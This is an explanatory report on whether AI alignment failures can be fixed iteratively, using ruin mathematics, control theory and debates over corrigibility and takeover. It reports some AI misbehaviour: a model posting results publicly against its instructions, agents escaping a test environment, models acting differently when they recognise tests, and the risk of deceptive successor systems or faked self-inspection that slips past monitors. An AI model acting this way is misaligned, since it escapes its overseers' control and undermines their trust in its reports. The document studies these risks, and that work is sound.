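# Ruin risk and the argument that AI mistakes can be corrected later

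## What does it mean to say that AI mistakes can be corrected later?

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems act as people intend. It is difficult because developers train a modern system on a great many examples rather than writing out its behavior line by line, and they cannot fully predict how it will behave. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a system as misaligned, roughly, when it tends to act against the intentions of its developers, its users or society at large. Sometimes this happens because the goal used in training is only a stand-in for what people want. In one experiment, training on human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were right, without improving the answers. Sometimes the system draws the wrong lesson from its examples. Researchers trained an agent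 to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

Many developers and researchers expect to deal with AI faults as they would with faults in any other technology: build a system, observe what goes wrong, repair it and try again. This report calls that loop iterative correction. Its critics mostly grant that it works on ordinary faults, but they worry about a failure that leaves nobody able to make the next repair. Wentworth (2022) argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* that if the loop works for alignment, humanity probably survives advanced AI, so the cases worth worrying about are mostly those in which the loop fails.

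A case from July 2026 shows how mistakes can be corrected after a model is released. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company trained for long-running tasks and released to some of its staff. The staff ran into failures that tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, added monitoring that covers a whole run of actions, gave users more control, and then restored limited access. The company follows this approach as a general principle, which it calls "iterative deployment". A statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* presents learning from the current system as the way to make the next one safe.

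### Four conditions

As a slogan, "we can fix it later" is hard to argue with, or against. It becomes a definite claim once one spells out what has to be true of the failures:

1. People notice them.
2. People can stop them.
3. The damage leaves people able to act.
4. Repairs come faster than new failures.

OpenAI's July case clearly met the first three. It provides little evidence about the fourth, because one round of repairs isn't enough to tell whether repairs are keeping pace.

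*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) derives a list similar to this one from the theory of control. It defines being in control as being able to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. That requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and enough capacity to deal with obstacles, including enough time to react. The paper adds that control comes in degrees and always belongs to somebody, so one group may have it while another has lost it. The four conditions therefore need to specify which people they mean. A company that can still retrain its model has kept a form of control that the public may not have.

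The conditions rely on a correction channel, which is the people, tools and powers that let someone observe a system, stop it and change it. For a car, that means the driver, the dashboard, the brakes and the garage.

Correction can fail at different steps, and one of them is noticing the mistake. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on the manager's dashboard. The developers soon stop reporting errors, the software fails silently, and customers are no better off. Wentworth thinks that training AI systems on human approval has the same effect, because it removes the faults that evaluators see and favors those they overlook. Mistakes can also go unnoticed without anyone hiding them. Leaded gasoline, for example, made engines run more smoothly, and its harms took decades to show.

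A failure that has been stopped can also start again. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates containing a runaway AI system from neutralizing it, because a contained system might have left dormant copies on other machines and could start up again once the emergency measures end. Repairs can also fall behind new faults. A team that repairs eight faults a month while ten new ones appear will have 24 more open faults at the end of the year, even if every repair succeeds.

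The loss of Viking 1 is a clear example of a mistake that damaged the channel needed to correct it. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) describes how NASA lost the lander after it had worked on Mars for six years. Engineers could not repair it in person, so they had built it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its aging battery. A small mistake in the update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and no later update could get through.

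Viking also shows that the four conditions are not equally important. A developer can miss one failure and catch the next without much harm, and a backlog of repairs can shrink again. But people must always remain able to act, because nobody can correct anything after a failure that takes that ability away.

### Damage and ruin

A simple model has three states: working, damaged and permanently ruined. It moves in rounds, each of which might be a training run, a product release or a year. Most rounds that start in the working state also end there, but some end in damage, and a few may lead straight to ruin. From the damaged state, repair leads back to working, while another failure may lead to ruin.

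An absorbing state is one that a process can enter but never leave. Such states are not bad in themselves; the last square of Snakes and Ladders is one. Ruin means entering an absorbing state that wipes out all further gains. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) gives the two standard examples: a gambler who has lost everything and so cannot return to the game, and a species that has gone extinct. The gambler, as Taleb and colleagues note, can take a job, save up and come back, but the species has no outside source of help. Losing Viking 1 was likewise final for the mission but not for NASA. Any claim about ruin therefore has to specify who is ruined. In the argument about AI, it is humanity, which has no outside source of help either.

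A failure is recoverable if people can still notice the harm, stop it and repair enough to continue. Recovery can be expensive or incomplete. For example, a kitchen fire that the family puts out is recoverable even if the kitchen never looks the same.

The hazard is the probability of ruin in one round, given survival up to that round. An example is a motorist's chance of dying on tomorrow's drive after surviving all the earlier ones. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) applies the idea to learning agents that nobody resets after a mistake. It divides the states of an agent's environment into recoverable and absorbing ones, and tracks the chance at each step of moving from a recoverable state to an absorbing one. The picture above includes a separate damaged state because the hazard can differ there. For example, a household that has spent its savings on a new roof is still solvent, but a broken boiler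 could bankrupt it.

The remaining term is "critical try", an attempt whose failure would prevent any further attempt. A parachute jump without a reserve chute is one. Strictly speaking, so is a sip from a bottle of water, because the water could be poisoned. *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) uses the water example to show that a critical try need not be frightening. How much a critical try should worry anyone depends on how likely it is to fail.

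### Many small risks, or one decisive attempt

Two arguments lead from these definitions to the conclusion that AI mistakes may not be correctable later. People on both sides conflate them, but a good answer to one may not answer the other.

One argument is that small risks of ruin accumulate. Taleb and colleagues describe someone who accepts a tiny risk of ruin as a one-off, survives, and then has the same reason to accept it again. If the risk stays at one in ten thousand each time, no single exposure looks reckless, but the chance of eventual ruin approaches certainty as the number of exposures grows. The mathematics of ruin addresses how fast that chance rises and whether it must still approach certainty if the risk per exposure falls over time.

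The other argument doesn't depend on repetition. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI), refers to a "first critical try" at alignment, and Carlsmith later worked out what that could mean. Suppose an AI system gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning roughly that it could kill or disempower all humans if it tried. Before then, people are safe at least partly because an attempt would fail. Afterward, their safety depends on the system not trying. Several systems acting together might also hold this advantage. People might not recognize when this happens, and later, more powerful systems could bring further critical tries.

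Yudkowsky uses the Maginot Line to answer the objection that AI development consists of thousands of small steps, most of them harmless when they go wrong. France began building these fortifications in 1929, and Germany bypassed them in 1940 by coming through the Ardennes forest. French troops could lose any number of skirmishes without losing the war, but France had only one attempt at the war as a whole, and everything it had tried along the way counted toward that attempt. It seems logically right that surviving individual failures does not guarantee surviving the whole, though this does not show that AI resembles the war.

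People may still be able to learn about alignment before the one critical try. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has accused Yudkowsky of sliding between "you have one critical try" and "you cannot learn about alignment from experiments", an objection quoted in the discussion below *Irretrievability*. Whether or not that charge is fair to the earlier writing, the 2026 essay explicitly rejects the second claim. Carlsmith points out that people have sometimes done very complicated things right the first time, such as the moon landing, by practicing where the stakes were lower. People still disagree about how much practice on weaker systems helps once a system is strong enough for its failure to be fatal.

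The two arguments therefore need different replies. Answering the accumulation argument requires showing that the hazard falls quickly enough or that the exposures stop. Showing that the next exposure is very probably safe is not enough. One can respond to the argument about a critical try by showing that the try is very probably safe, or by avoiding it altogether. To avoid it, Carlsmith favors keeping the rest of the world strong enough that no single AI system could ever take over, but considers it much harder to rule out a takeover by many systems together.

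In a third route to ruin, damage builds up and makes later shocks more dangerous. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a sudden, decisive catastrophe with an "accumulative" one, in which many lesser disruptions weaken markets, democratic institutions and public trust until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. This differs from the accumulated risk of playing Russian roulette repeatedly, where a person who survives a round is as healthy as before. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, each disruption leaves damage that raises the hazard. Iterative correction should work comparatively well here, because prompt repair lowers the hazard again, whereas repair between rounds of roulette doesn't change the odds.

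### Which outcomes are absorbing

Extinction is undoubtedly an absorbing state. So is permanent disempowerment, in which people live on but can never regain control over the decisions that shape their future. Disempowerment is absorbing only if it is permanent, and it may be hard to tell at the time whether it is. A related term, lock-in, refers to a lasting arrangement of power or values that those living under it can no longer change.

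Disasters that fall short of these can be enormous without being absorbing. In 1954 the United States tested Castle Bravo, a thermonuclear bomb that yielded 15 megatons instead of the 6 its designers expected. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) reports that the fallout killed people and exposed more than a thousand to serious radiation. The error was terrible, but it left plenty of people able to study it. Taleb and colleagues make the same distinction in the abstract when they deny that destroying everything is only ten times as bad as destroying a tenth, which leaves nine-tenths able to rebuild.

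A change can be irreversible without causing ruin. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, call a change practically irreversible if no motivated group could undo it, even with all its knowledge and resources. Electricity and nuclear weapons both qualify, but people living with them can still notice and correct mistakes.

Definitions of "loss of control" in the AI literature do not always make this distinction. Bengio and colleagues apply the term to situations in which regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible", but later correction is possible only in the first case. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) does better in principle because it grades scenarios by persistence as well as severity. It defines "bounded" loss of control as very damaging but possible to contain, and "strict"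 loss of control as permanent, as with extinction. In practice, it estimates both persistence and severity from economic impact, so its chart cannot identify an outcome that is permanent but has little economic impact. It also leaves out disempowerment as too uncertain.

Gruetzemacher also distinguishes losses of control that are extremely costly to reverse from those that are impossible to reverse, and treats the boundary between them as one people can move. In Gruetzemacher's account, permanent loss of control need not mean extinction, but it would lock in whatever future followed. Preparation might keep some situations from reaching that point. For example, if people can still shut down power plants by a physical means that no software can override, an AI's escape that would have been impossible to reverse may become only extremely costly to reverse.

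## Why do many developers and researchers expect to correct AI failures as they appear?

The argument that AI failures can be corrected later relies on several mechanisms, which help meet different conditions for correction. For example, releasing systems gradually helps people notice failures but does not by itself help people stop them.

### Learning from systems in use

OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a sudden jump. On that view, people can only practice for the moment, and it makes sense to treat today's weak systems with exaggerated caution. OpenAI did this when it initially withheld GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI explains that it now expects a series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last. If so, today's system resembles the next one closely enough that developers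 can learn about the next by releasing today's, which makes release a safety measure. Gradual release also gives society time to adapt, whereas a developer that holds everything back for three years makes users and regulators face three years of change at once.

Proponents add that some lessons come only from use, as with the long-running model that OpenAI paused in 2026. Earlier models that ran into a restriction usually stopped and went back to the user, but this one often kept trying. OpenAI told it to post some results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but it also submitted them to a public code repository to follow the repository's instructions. Staff found that part of the trouble was that the model lost track of its instructions during long runs. Training it to remember them kept it aligned for longer.

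Iterative deployment therefore mainly helps people notice failures and gives them information for fixing them. It relies on people still being able to act after something goes wrong. OpenAI doesn't assume this will always be the case. It describes lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive", and expects that some models may become too risky to release normally. It might then restrict those models to trusted users, or release only the tools the models have produced.

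Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, argued that the 2025 text put the burden of proof in the wrong place because it favored releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Such a rule may be tolerable for ordinary faults, but it offers no protection when the first incontrovertible evidence of a failure is the disaster itself.

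### What OpenAI changed in 2026

By November 2026, OpenAI wanted failures to appear first in contained settings. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's lifecycle into research, internal deployment and external deployment. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*, an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), reports that a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and that OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short. During research, the company does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm, so it trains frontier models without internet access and monitors everything they do. Once staff use a model for real work, it can access the internet and the company's source code, and OpenAI relies more on the model's own alignment. The company tightened these rules after its agents broke out of a test environment in July.

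To make its research models easier to stop, OpenAI built a central off switch called *Control Room*. It halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also if the control system goes down. The 35 seconds start at the decision, so if people take a week to notice a problem, the model may have been running for that whole week.

OpenAI also partly answered Brundage in September with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (In reinforcement learning, a model tries things and training strengthens whatever scores well.) OpenAI aspires to make this documentation a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. Such a rule puts the burden on the developer to show that continuing is safe.

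On November 30, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limits on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, they suggest that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Labs would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold. But Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't set the first limit or say who would check that labs obey it.

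The 2026 version makes a more modest claim than the 2025 one: developers can correct failures as they appear, provided the dangerous ones first appear somewhere contained. Containment makes it more likely that people will still be able to act after a failure, but it also makes failures harder to notice, because a model may behave differently in a sealed test than in the world. An OpenAI researcher's *Personal Statement on AI Risk* warns that models now recognize tests so well that developers are losing the ability to see how they act when they believe nobody is watching. If that is right, good test results will become less and less informative.

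### Anthropic's empirical approach

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, follows a similar practice because it is uncertain how hard alignment will be. Its 2023 statement *Core Views on AI Safety* argued that nobody knows whether alignment will prove easy, very hard or practically impossible, and that researchers can study many of the problems only on highly capable models. On this view, building such models is partly a way to find out how hard the problem is.

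In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. Hubinger thinks developers could manage if they only had to train away misbehavior that they could easily detect, and compares that task to building a steam engine. Correcting faults that are difficult to detect is harder.

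Under the empirical approach, developers iterate partly to learn whether iteration will be enough. This seems sensible as long as any evidence that it won't be enough comes early and is clear enough to make people stop.

Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on AI development and delayed the first stage of training for the company's next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. Both measures give developers more time to fix existing failures before the next model introduces new ones. However, a 14-day wait would not reveal a fault that appears only after months of use.

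### What delay costs

Proponents of continued building argue that waiting can also do harm. Altman and Brockman call it "imperative" to continue, and point to faster scientific discovery and help in finding treatments for disease. For a patient who dies before a treatment arrives, the harm from delay is permanent. Delay can also put careful companies at a disadvantage. According to Constantin, OpenAI says that its pause in September came at "a real competitive cost", and argues for shared rules so that cautious labs don't fall behind.

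One argument against delay is that AI gives people who protect computer systems only a brief advantage over attackers, a period that OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls a "defender's window". If attackers will have equally good tools in a year, defenders who wait six months lose half their time to find and fix weaknesses. OpenAI also wants governments to agree on some safeguards now and strengthen them as they learn from experience.

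These harms are real, but they depend on what is delayed and for how long. Defenders can get existing models quickly without anyone training a stronger one. A six-week delay also does far less harm than a ten-year one. Even after a large loss from delay, people can still change course, which they can't do after ruin. Delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of ruin enough, which depends on how people use the time.

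### Slow adoption and a resilient society

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect society to have plenty of time for correction. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but people gradually learned to manage. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to adopt them. Adoption tends to be slow because organizations have to change as well. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, since owners first had to rearrange their buildings and retrain their workers. Institutions demand more evidence and move even more slowly in medicine and other fields where mistakes can kill.

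On this view, AI failures reach society gradually and mostly in particular places, so people have a good chance of fixing them as they appear. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect institutions to test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with major ones, so an AI that follows its instructions to absurd lengths should fail long before anyone puts it in charge of something important.

They recommend making resilience the main aim of policy, which means preparing society to limit the damage from failures that nobody predicted and to recover from them. This supports the condition that people remain able to act. Resilience can work even if alignment fails, because much of the protection lies outside the AI system. For example, a bank that requires two people to approve a large transfer is safer whether the fraudulent request comes from a criminal or a faulty program.

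Slow adoption offers less protection within AI companies themselves. A hospital may take ten years to adopt a system, but the system's developer can give it access to the company's own code before hospitals know it exists. Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, worries about this route. AI systems that fully automate AI research would directly improve the systems that do the next round of research, which could speed up progress further. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) writes that he thinks full automation could take from several months to several years, and that he sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

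Narayanan and Kapoor give a partial answer by arguing that a more capable system doesn't automatically have more power over the world. They also regard a system that behaves well only in tests as an engineering problem for developers. But their argument that trust can be built gradually is weakest against such a system, because it would pass the minor tasks used to build that trust.

### Using AI systems to align their successors

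If AI progress speeds up, human researchers may be too slow to repair everything that goes wrong. Many developers therefore plan to use AI for the repairs. A system they trust for limited tasks would look for flaws in other models, design tests and suggest better training methods. People would check its work and use it to align a stronger system, which would help align the next one. *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes an essay in which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, lists "automated alignment researchers" among the things AI progress has been heading toward.

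The plan mainly supports two conditions: people notice failures, and they fix them faster than new ones appear. It is attractive because the ability to repair AI systems would grow as the systems do. In early examples from OpenAI, AI-written critiques have helped people notice flaws in other AI output, and the company has used the reasoning ability of its o1 model to improve that model's alignment.

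Critics object that the plan is itself untested and that its failure may be final. OpenAI believes greater intelligence can help to align superintelligence but admits that this is "not yet proven". People can check a weak assistant's work fairly easily, but the assistant is most valuable when it does work they could not have done themselves. A computer can check a mathematical proof line by line, but nobody has a comparable way to check whether a new training method will keep a superintelligent system honest. If the assistant is subtly wrong or deceptive, its successor may inherit the fault.

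Small risks of failure can add up when each AI system passes its alignment on to the next. If each handover has a 95 percent chance of preserving good alignment, and nobody repairs failures, the chance that ten handovers in a row succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. This estimate would be too low if each system also helped remove the errors it inherited.

### A basin of attraction around corrigibility

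An AI system is corrigible if it lets people inspect it, change it and shut it down, and doesn't manipulate them to prevent this. Christiano argued that such a system wouldn't have to be perfect at the start. Even with only a rough idea of what its overseer wants, it would know that the overseer wants that idea to become more accurate, so it would have a reason to help. Christiano compared developers' position to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than along a balance beam. People who stray a little from the path in a ravine tend to end up back on it, provided they don't leave the ravine altogether.

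This is the "basin of attraction" around corrigibility. If a system starts with error *e*₀ and each round of correction multiplies the error by *k*, the error after *n* rounds is *kⁿe*₀. If *k* is 0.8, ten rounds leave about 11 percent of the original error. If *k* is 1.1, because the system resists correction or its repairs do more harm than good, the error grows to about two and a half times its original size over ten rounds. People who believe in the basin expect *k* to stay below 1 for any system that starts close enough to corrigible.

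Such a system would help with most of the correction process by reporting its own faults, letting people stop it and helping them repair it. Max Harms, another alignment researcher, has proposed making corrigibility a system's only ultimate goal, hoping that a nearly corrigible system would help its makers make it fully corrigible.

In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), Jeremy Gillen disputes this picture. He imagines engineers who must build a new kind of cargo ship but can test it only on a lake. They will soon fix the leaks and the poor handling, but the ship must also survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, which they can't test on a lake. They can still succeed by estimating how hard waves hit and how fast steel rusts, and strengthening the parts accordingly.

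Gillen argues that AI developers have no such theory of what will happen when conditions change. They test a system while it has little power or experience. Later it might have run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about why it does what it does. A person may keep up a habit for years because it pleases their parents, then drop it when they first ask whether it is worth keeping. An AI's good behavior might rest on a similarly unexamined habit. The AI could be as unaware of this as its developers are, so even an honest system couldn't warn them.

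Pachocki, at OpenAI, sees much the same difficulty. *Alignment and distrust* (Reece, 2026) quotes his view that "the fundamental challenge of AI alignment is generalization", because smarter systems face situations increasingly unlike those in their training.

In Gillen's phrase, the feedback loop runs out of fuel. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, of which tests can reveal 90. If developers fix half of the remaining visible flaws in each round, about three are left after five rounds. Judging by the tests, 97 percent of the flaws are gone, but all ten hidden ones remain. In the formula, *k* is below 1 for the visible errors and equals 1 for the hidden ones. Training may even add to the hidden flaws by concealing a flaw instead of removing its cause, much as Wentworth's software developers stopped reporting errors.

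OpenAI's repair of its forgetful long-running model suggests that developers sometimes find the cause of a fault, at least once it has appeared. Gillen accepts that better tools and repairs improve the odds somewhat, but expects the gains to level off quickly.

Readers of the essay reasonably objected that a system might notice its goals starting to shift while it still wants to report this, which would let people catch the change partway. Gillen agreed this could happen when a change is gradual, but expected many changes to be too fast or too messy to catch. Another reader pointed out that people often lose their religious faith in stages. Gillen thought this a decent analogy, with developers like a pastor who tries to catch the doubts in time and sometimes succeeds. Gillen concludes that this way of building advanced AI is "near guaranteed to fail". That conclusion rests on imagining the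 flaws that could escape testing, and Gillen concedes that someone who sets out to find such flaws may overestimate the danger.

Harms (2025) is also pessimistic, but less certain. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* responds to Wentworth's essay on the failure of iterative design by imagining a fairly favorable case. The AI, called Yunna, is about as capable as a thousand brilliant people working at high speed. It thinks in readable language, and a very cautious team watches it closely. Its training has given it a good but flawed grasp of corrigibility, which the team tries to improve.

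Harms estimates a 25 percent chance that a sudden jump in ability ruins the attempt, a 50 percent chance that deception does, and a 70 percent chance that confusion about what corrigibility means does. If these are independent, the chance of escaping all three is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11 percent. Harms offers the numbers as thinking out loud, and independence is a strong assumption. If the three dangers tend to occur together, the chance of success could be higher, but no more than 30 percent. Harms would still call the attempt reckless, and disagrees with Wentworth only about whether anyone can know in advance that it would fail.

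Below the post, Harms and Wentworth debate what an AI's good behavior can prove. Harms expects a nearly corrigible system to search its own mind for hidden schemes. Wentworth replies that training can reward only output that looks like such a search, and that faking one may be easier than doing it. Harms then compares the AI to an algebra student. A teacher can set harder questions, check for hidden devices and leave the room, and each test the student passes is some evidence of real understanding. Wentworth thinks this reasoning usually goes wrong in practice because people misunderstand how the thing they measure relates to the thing they care about, so they may be reassured by a result that should worry them.

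## When do repeated small risks add up to ruin?

People who expect to correct AI failures as they appear usually expect each repair to teach developers something that makes the next round a little safer. Whether that is enough to keep small risks from adding up to ruin depends on how quickly the risk falls from one round to the next.

### Three hazards that start at 5 percent

Anyone who survives *n* rounds has survived each of them in turn. If the hazards are *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on, the chance of surviving the first *n* rounds is

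*Sₙ* = (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂) … (1 − *hₙ*)

The rounds don't have to be independent, because each hazard already takes survival up to that round for granted.

Logarithms turn the product into a sum. For a small hazard, −ln(1 − *h*) is almost exactly *h*, so the chance of survival is roughly *e* to the power of minus the sum of the hazards. Statisticians call the exact version of this sum the cumulative hazard. *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021), a review of statistics on human lifespans, explains that the chance of survival falls to zero only if the cumulative hazard grows without limit. If it levels off, some individuals never fail, and statisticians sometimes call their share the "cure fraction". So long-run survival is possible only if the hazards have a finite sum.

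Suppose first that nobody learns anything, so the hazard stays at 5 percent per round. The chance of surviving 100 rounds is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent, and ruin is more likely than not by round 14. The same curve may describe how AI agents fail at long tasks. According to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), an agent that has a constant chance of failing in each minute of work and succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks should succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 19 minutes. Those failures are recoverable, unlike ruin, so the two cases share only the shape of the curve.

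Now suppose the hazard falls by a fifth each round, from 5 percent to 4 percent to 3.2 percent and so on. These hazards never add up to more than 25 percent, and the chance of surviving forever is about 78 percent. Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, measures such sequences in "years at risk". Here the figure is about five, so surviving forever is roughly as likely as surviving five rounds at the original 5 percent.

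In the third case, the hazard in round *n* is 5 percent divided by *n*, so it falls to 2.5 percent in round 2 and 0.05 percent in round 100. Although the hazard keeps falling, the sum of the hazards grows without limit, so ruin is certain in the end. Each doubling of the number of rounds lowers the chance of survival by about 3.4 percent of its current value.

| Hazard | Survive 10 rounds | Survive 100 rounds | Survive a million rounds | Survive forever |
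|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 5% | 60% | 0.6% | practically 0 | 0 |
| Falls by a fifth each round | 80% | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| 5%/*n* in round *n* | 86% | 77% | 49% | 0 |

The 5%/*n* hazard makes ruin certain eventually, but for more than 80 rounds it leaves a higher chance of survival than the hazard that falls by a fifth each round. Under the 5%/*n* hazard, the chance of having survived is still about 49 percent after a million rounds, which at one round a year is longer than our species has existed. It would take more than 10³⁹ rounds for that chance to fall to 1 percent. Knowing that ruin is certain eventually may therefore tell us very little about the risk over any period that people care about.

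Over long periods, the speed of learning usually matters more than the initial hazard. A constant hazard of 0.1 percent starts fifty times lower than the 5%/*n* hazard and is still safer after 100 rounds. After 1,000 rounds, though, the chance of survival is 37 percent with the constant hazard and 69 percent with the falling one.

### What might make the hazard fall

The economic model in *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) produces all three patterns. In the model, a planner divides a growing income between consumption and safety while new technology keeps pushing the hazard up. The result depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is above 1, people eventually have so little use for more consumption that they spend heavily on safety. The hazard then falls exponentially, and civilization has a chance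 of lasting. If γ equals 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is time, which is too slow to give civilization that chance. If γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a constant level.

In one simulation, Trammell and Aschenbrenner set γ at 1.5 and today's hazard at about 0.1 percent a year. The hazard rises for roughly another 25 years before it starts to fall, and the chance of long-term survival is about 65 percent. That figure shouldn't reassure anyone much, because they chose the inputs partly to make the graph clear and assumed a planner who always spends the right amount on safety. But unlike the bare arithmetic, the model includes a reason why the hazard might fall.

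Learning also has to outpace whatever makes each round more dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures divide the hazard by (1 + *t*)² while technology multiplies it by (1 + *t*)*ᵏ*. Survival is possible if *k* is below 1. If technology speeds up so that *k* is 1.5, and safety work continues at the same pace, the hazard still falls every year, but too slowly for the sum to stay finite, and ruin becomes certain. The need for the hazard to fall fast enough is a stricter version of the condition that repairs must come faster than new failures. A developer could truthfully report that every year was safer than the last even though eventual ruin was certain.

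### When people repair most of the damage

So far each round has ended in either survival or ruin. The outcome is less obvious when a round can also leave the system damaged. Suppose that a working system has a 10 percent chance of damage per round. In each later round that it starts damaged, there is an 80 percent chance that people repair it, a 5 percent chance of ruin, and a 15 percent chance that it stays damaged.

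An episode of damage can end only in repair or ruin, so the chance that it ends in repair is 0.80/0.85, or about 94 percent. Someone who watched ten episodes would have a 55 percent chance of seeing all ten end in repair.

On average, one episode in 17 ends in ruin. The system works for an average of ten rounds before each episode, which lasts about 1.2 rounds. Seventeen of these cycles take 190 rounds, which is the average time to ruin. A few very long runs raise this average, and half of all runs end by about round 132.

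Ruin is certain here because every state has some route to an absorbing state, one the process can't leave. LibreTexts' *Absorbing Markov Chains*, an online textbook chapter, proves that any such process with finitely many states and fixed odds is certain to be absorbed eventually. For some number of rounds *m*, the chance of avoiding absorption from any starting state is at most *p*, which is below 1. The chance of avoiding it for 2*m* rounds is then at most *p*², for 3*m* rounds at most *p*³, and so on toward zero.

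Faster repair postpones ruin but doesn't prevent it. If people repair the damage in 80 percent of damaged rounds, and each damaged round has a 5 percent chance of ruin, the average time to ruin is 190 rounds. Repairing only 40 percent lowers the average to 110, while keeping the repair rate at 80 percent and cutting the chance of ruin to 1 percent raises it to 910. The large gain from making damage less likely to end in ruin supports Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on resilience.

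The theorem leaves open which absorbing state the process will reach. In a LibreTexts example, a man wanders at random between his home and a bar and stays at whichever he reaches first. If he starts midway between them, he has an even chance of ending up at home. Similarly, if the damaged system also has a 1 percent chance in each working round of reaching a state in which it can never come to harm again, its chance of ruin falls from 100 percent to 37 percent. An AI developer might hope that a proven alignment method, or a lasting agreement not to build certain systems, would be such a state, though it isn't obvious that either would be permanent.

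### What a buffer protects against

A buffer is capital or slack that absorbs losses before ruin. The classic way to study one is a gambler who wins one unit with probability *p* and loses one with probability *q* = 1 − *p* in every round. Columbia University's *Gambler's Ruin Problem*, a set of lecture notes, shows that if *p* is one half or less, a gambler who never stops will certainly go broke. In a favorable game, a gambler who starts with *k* units goes broke with probability

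(*q*/*p*)*ᵏ*

To derive the formula, let *R* be the chance that a gambler who starts with one unit ever loses it. The gambler either loses the first bet, with probability *q*, or wins it, with probability *p*, and then has two units to lose. Losing two units means losing one and then another, which has probability *R*². So *R* = *q* + *pR*², and the solutions are *R* = 1 and *R* = *q*/*p*. If the game is favorable, the smaller solution, *q*/*p*, applies.

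Lancaster University's *Repeated trials and simple random walks* extends this to a gambler with *k* units, who takes one unit at a time out of a pocket and plays until it is gone. The gambler is ruined only if this happens *k* times in a row, so the probability of ruin is *Rᵏ*, where *R* is the probability of ruin when starting with one unit.

A gambler who has a 60 percent chance of winning each one-unit bet goes broke 67 percent of the time when starting with one unit, 1.7 percent with ten, and 0.03 percent with twenty. A modest buffer greatly reduces the risk because a gambler who survives the early rounds tends to move further from zero. The chance of going broke in each round, given survival so far, falls quickly enough that its sum over all rounds is finite.

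All of this depends on losing one unit at a time. A gambler with ten units who can lose twenty in one round may go broke on the first bet. A larger buffer solves that problem if the worst loss has a fixed size, since a growing fortune will eventually exceed it. It doesn't help against a loss that takes everything. If every round also carries a 0.1 percent chance of such a loss, even a gambler with a million units has at most a 37 percent chance of lasting 1,000 rounds, because the buffer does not reduce this constant hazard. Insurers face a related problem with very large claims, and the Kelly criterion concerns how much of a fortune to stake.

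Extra copies are another kind of buffer, and Eubanks shows that they have the same weakness. Suppose a hard drive has a 50 percent chance of failing each year. The owner keeps the data on one drive in the first year and two in the second, adds another every year, and replaces any that fail. If the drives fail independently, the data has a 29 percent chance of lasting forever. But if some event, such as a comet strike, has even a tiny constant chance each year of destroying every copy at once, the data is certain to be lost eventually.

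AI developers use several layers of protection so that one can catch what another misses. If one monitor misses 10 percent of dangerous actions and another independently misses 10 percent, together they miss 1 percent. But two monitors trained on the same examples may well miss the same actions, and then the second adds little. A failure that destroys the channel for sending corrections, as the faulty update to Viking 1 did, removes all the layers at once.

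### The argument for precaution

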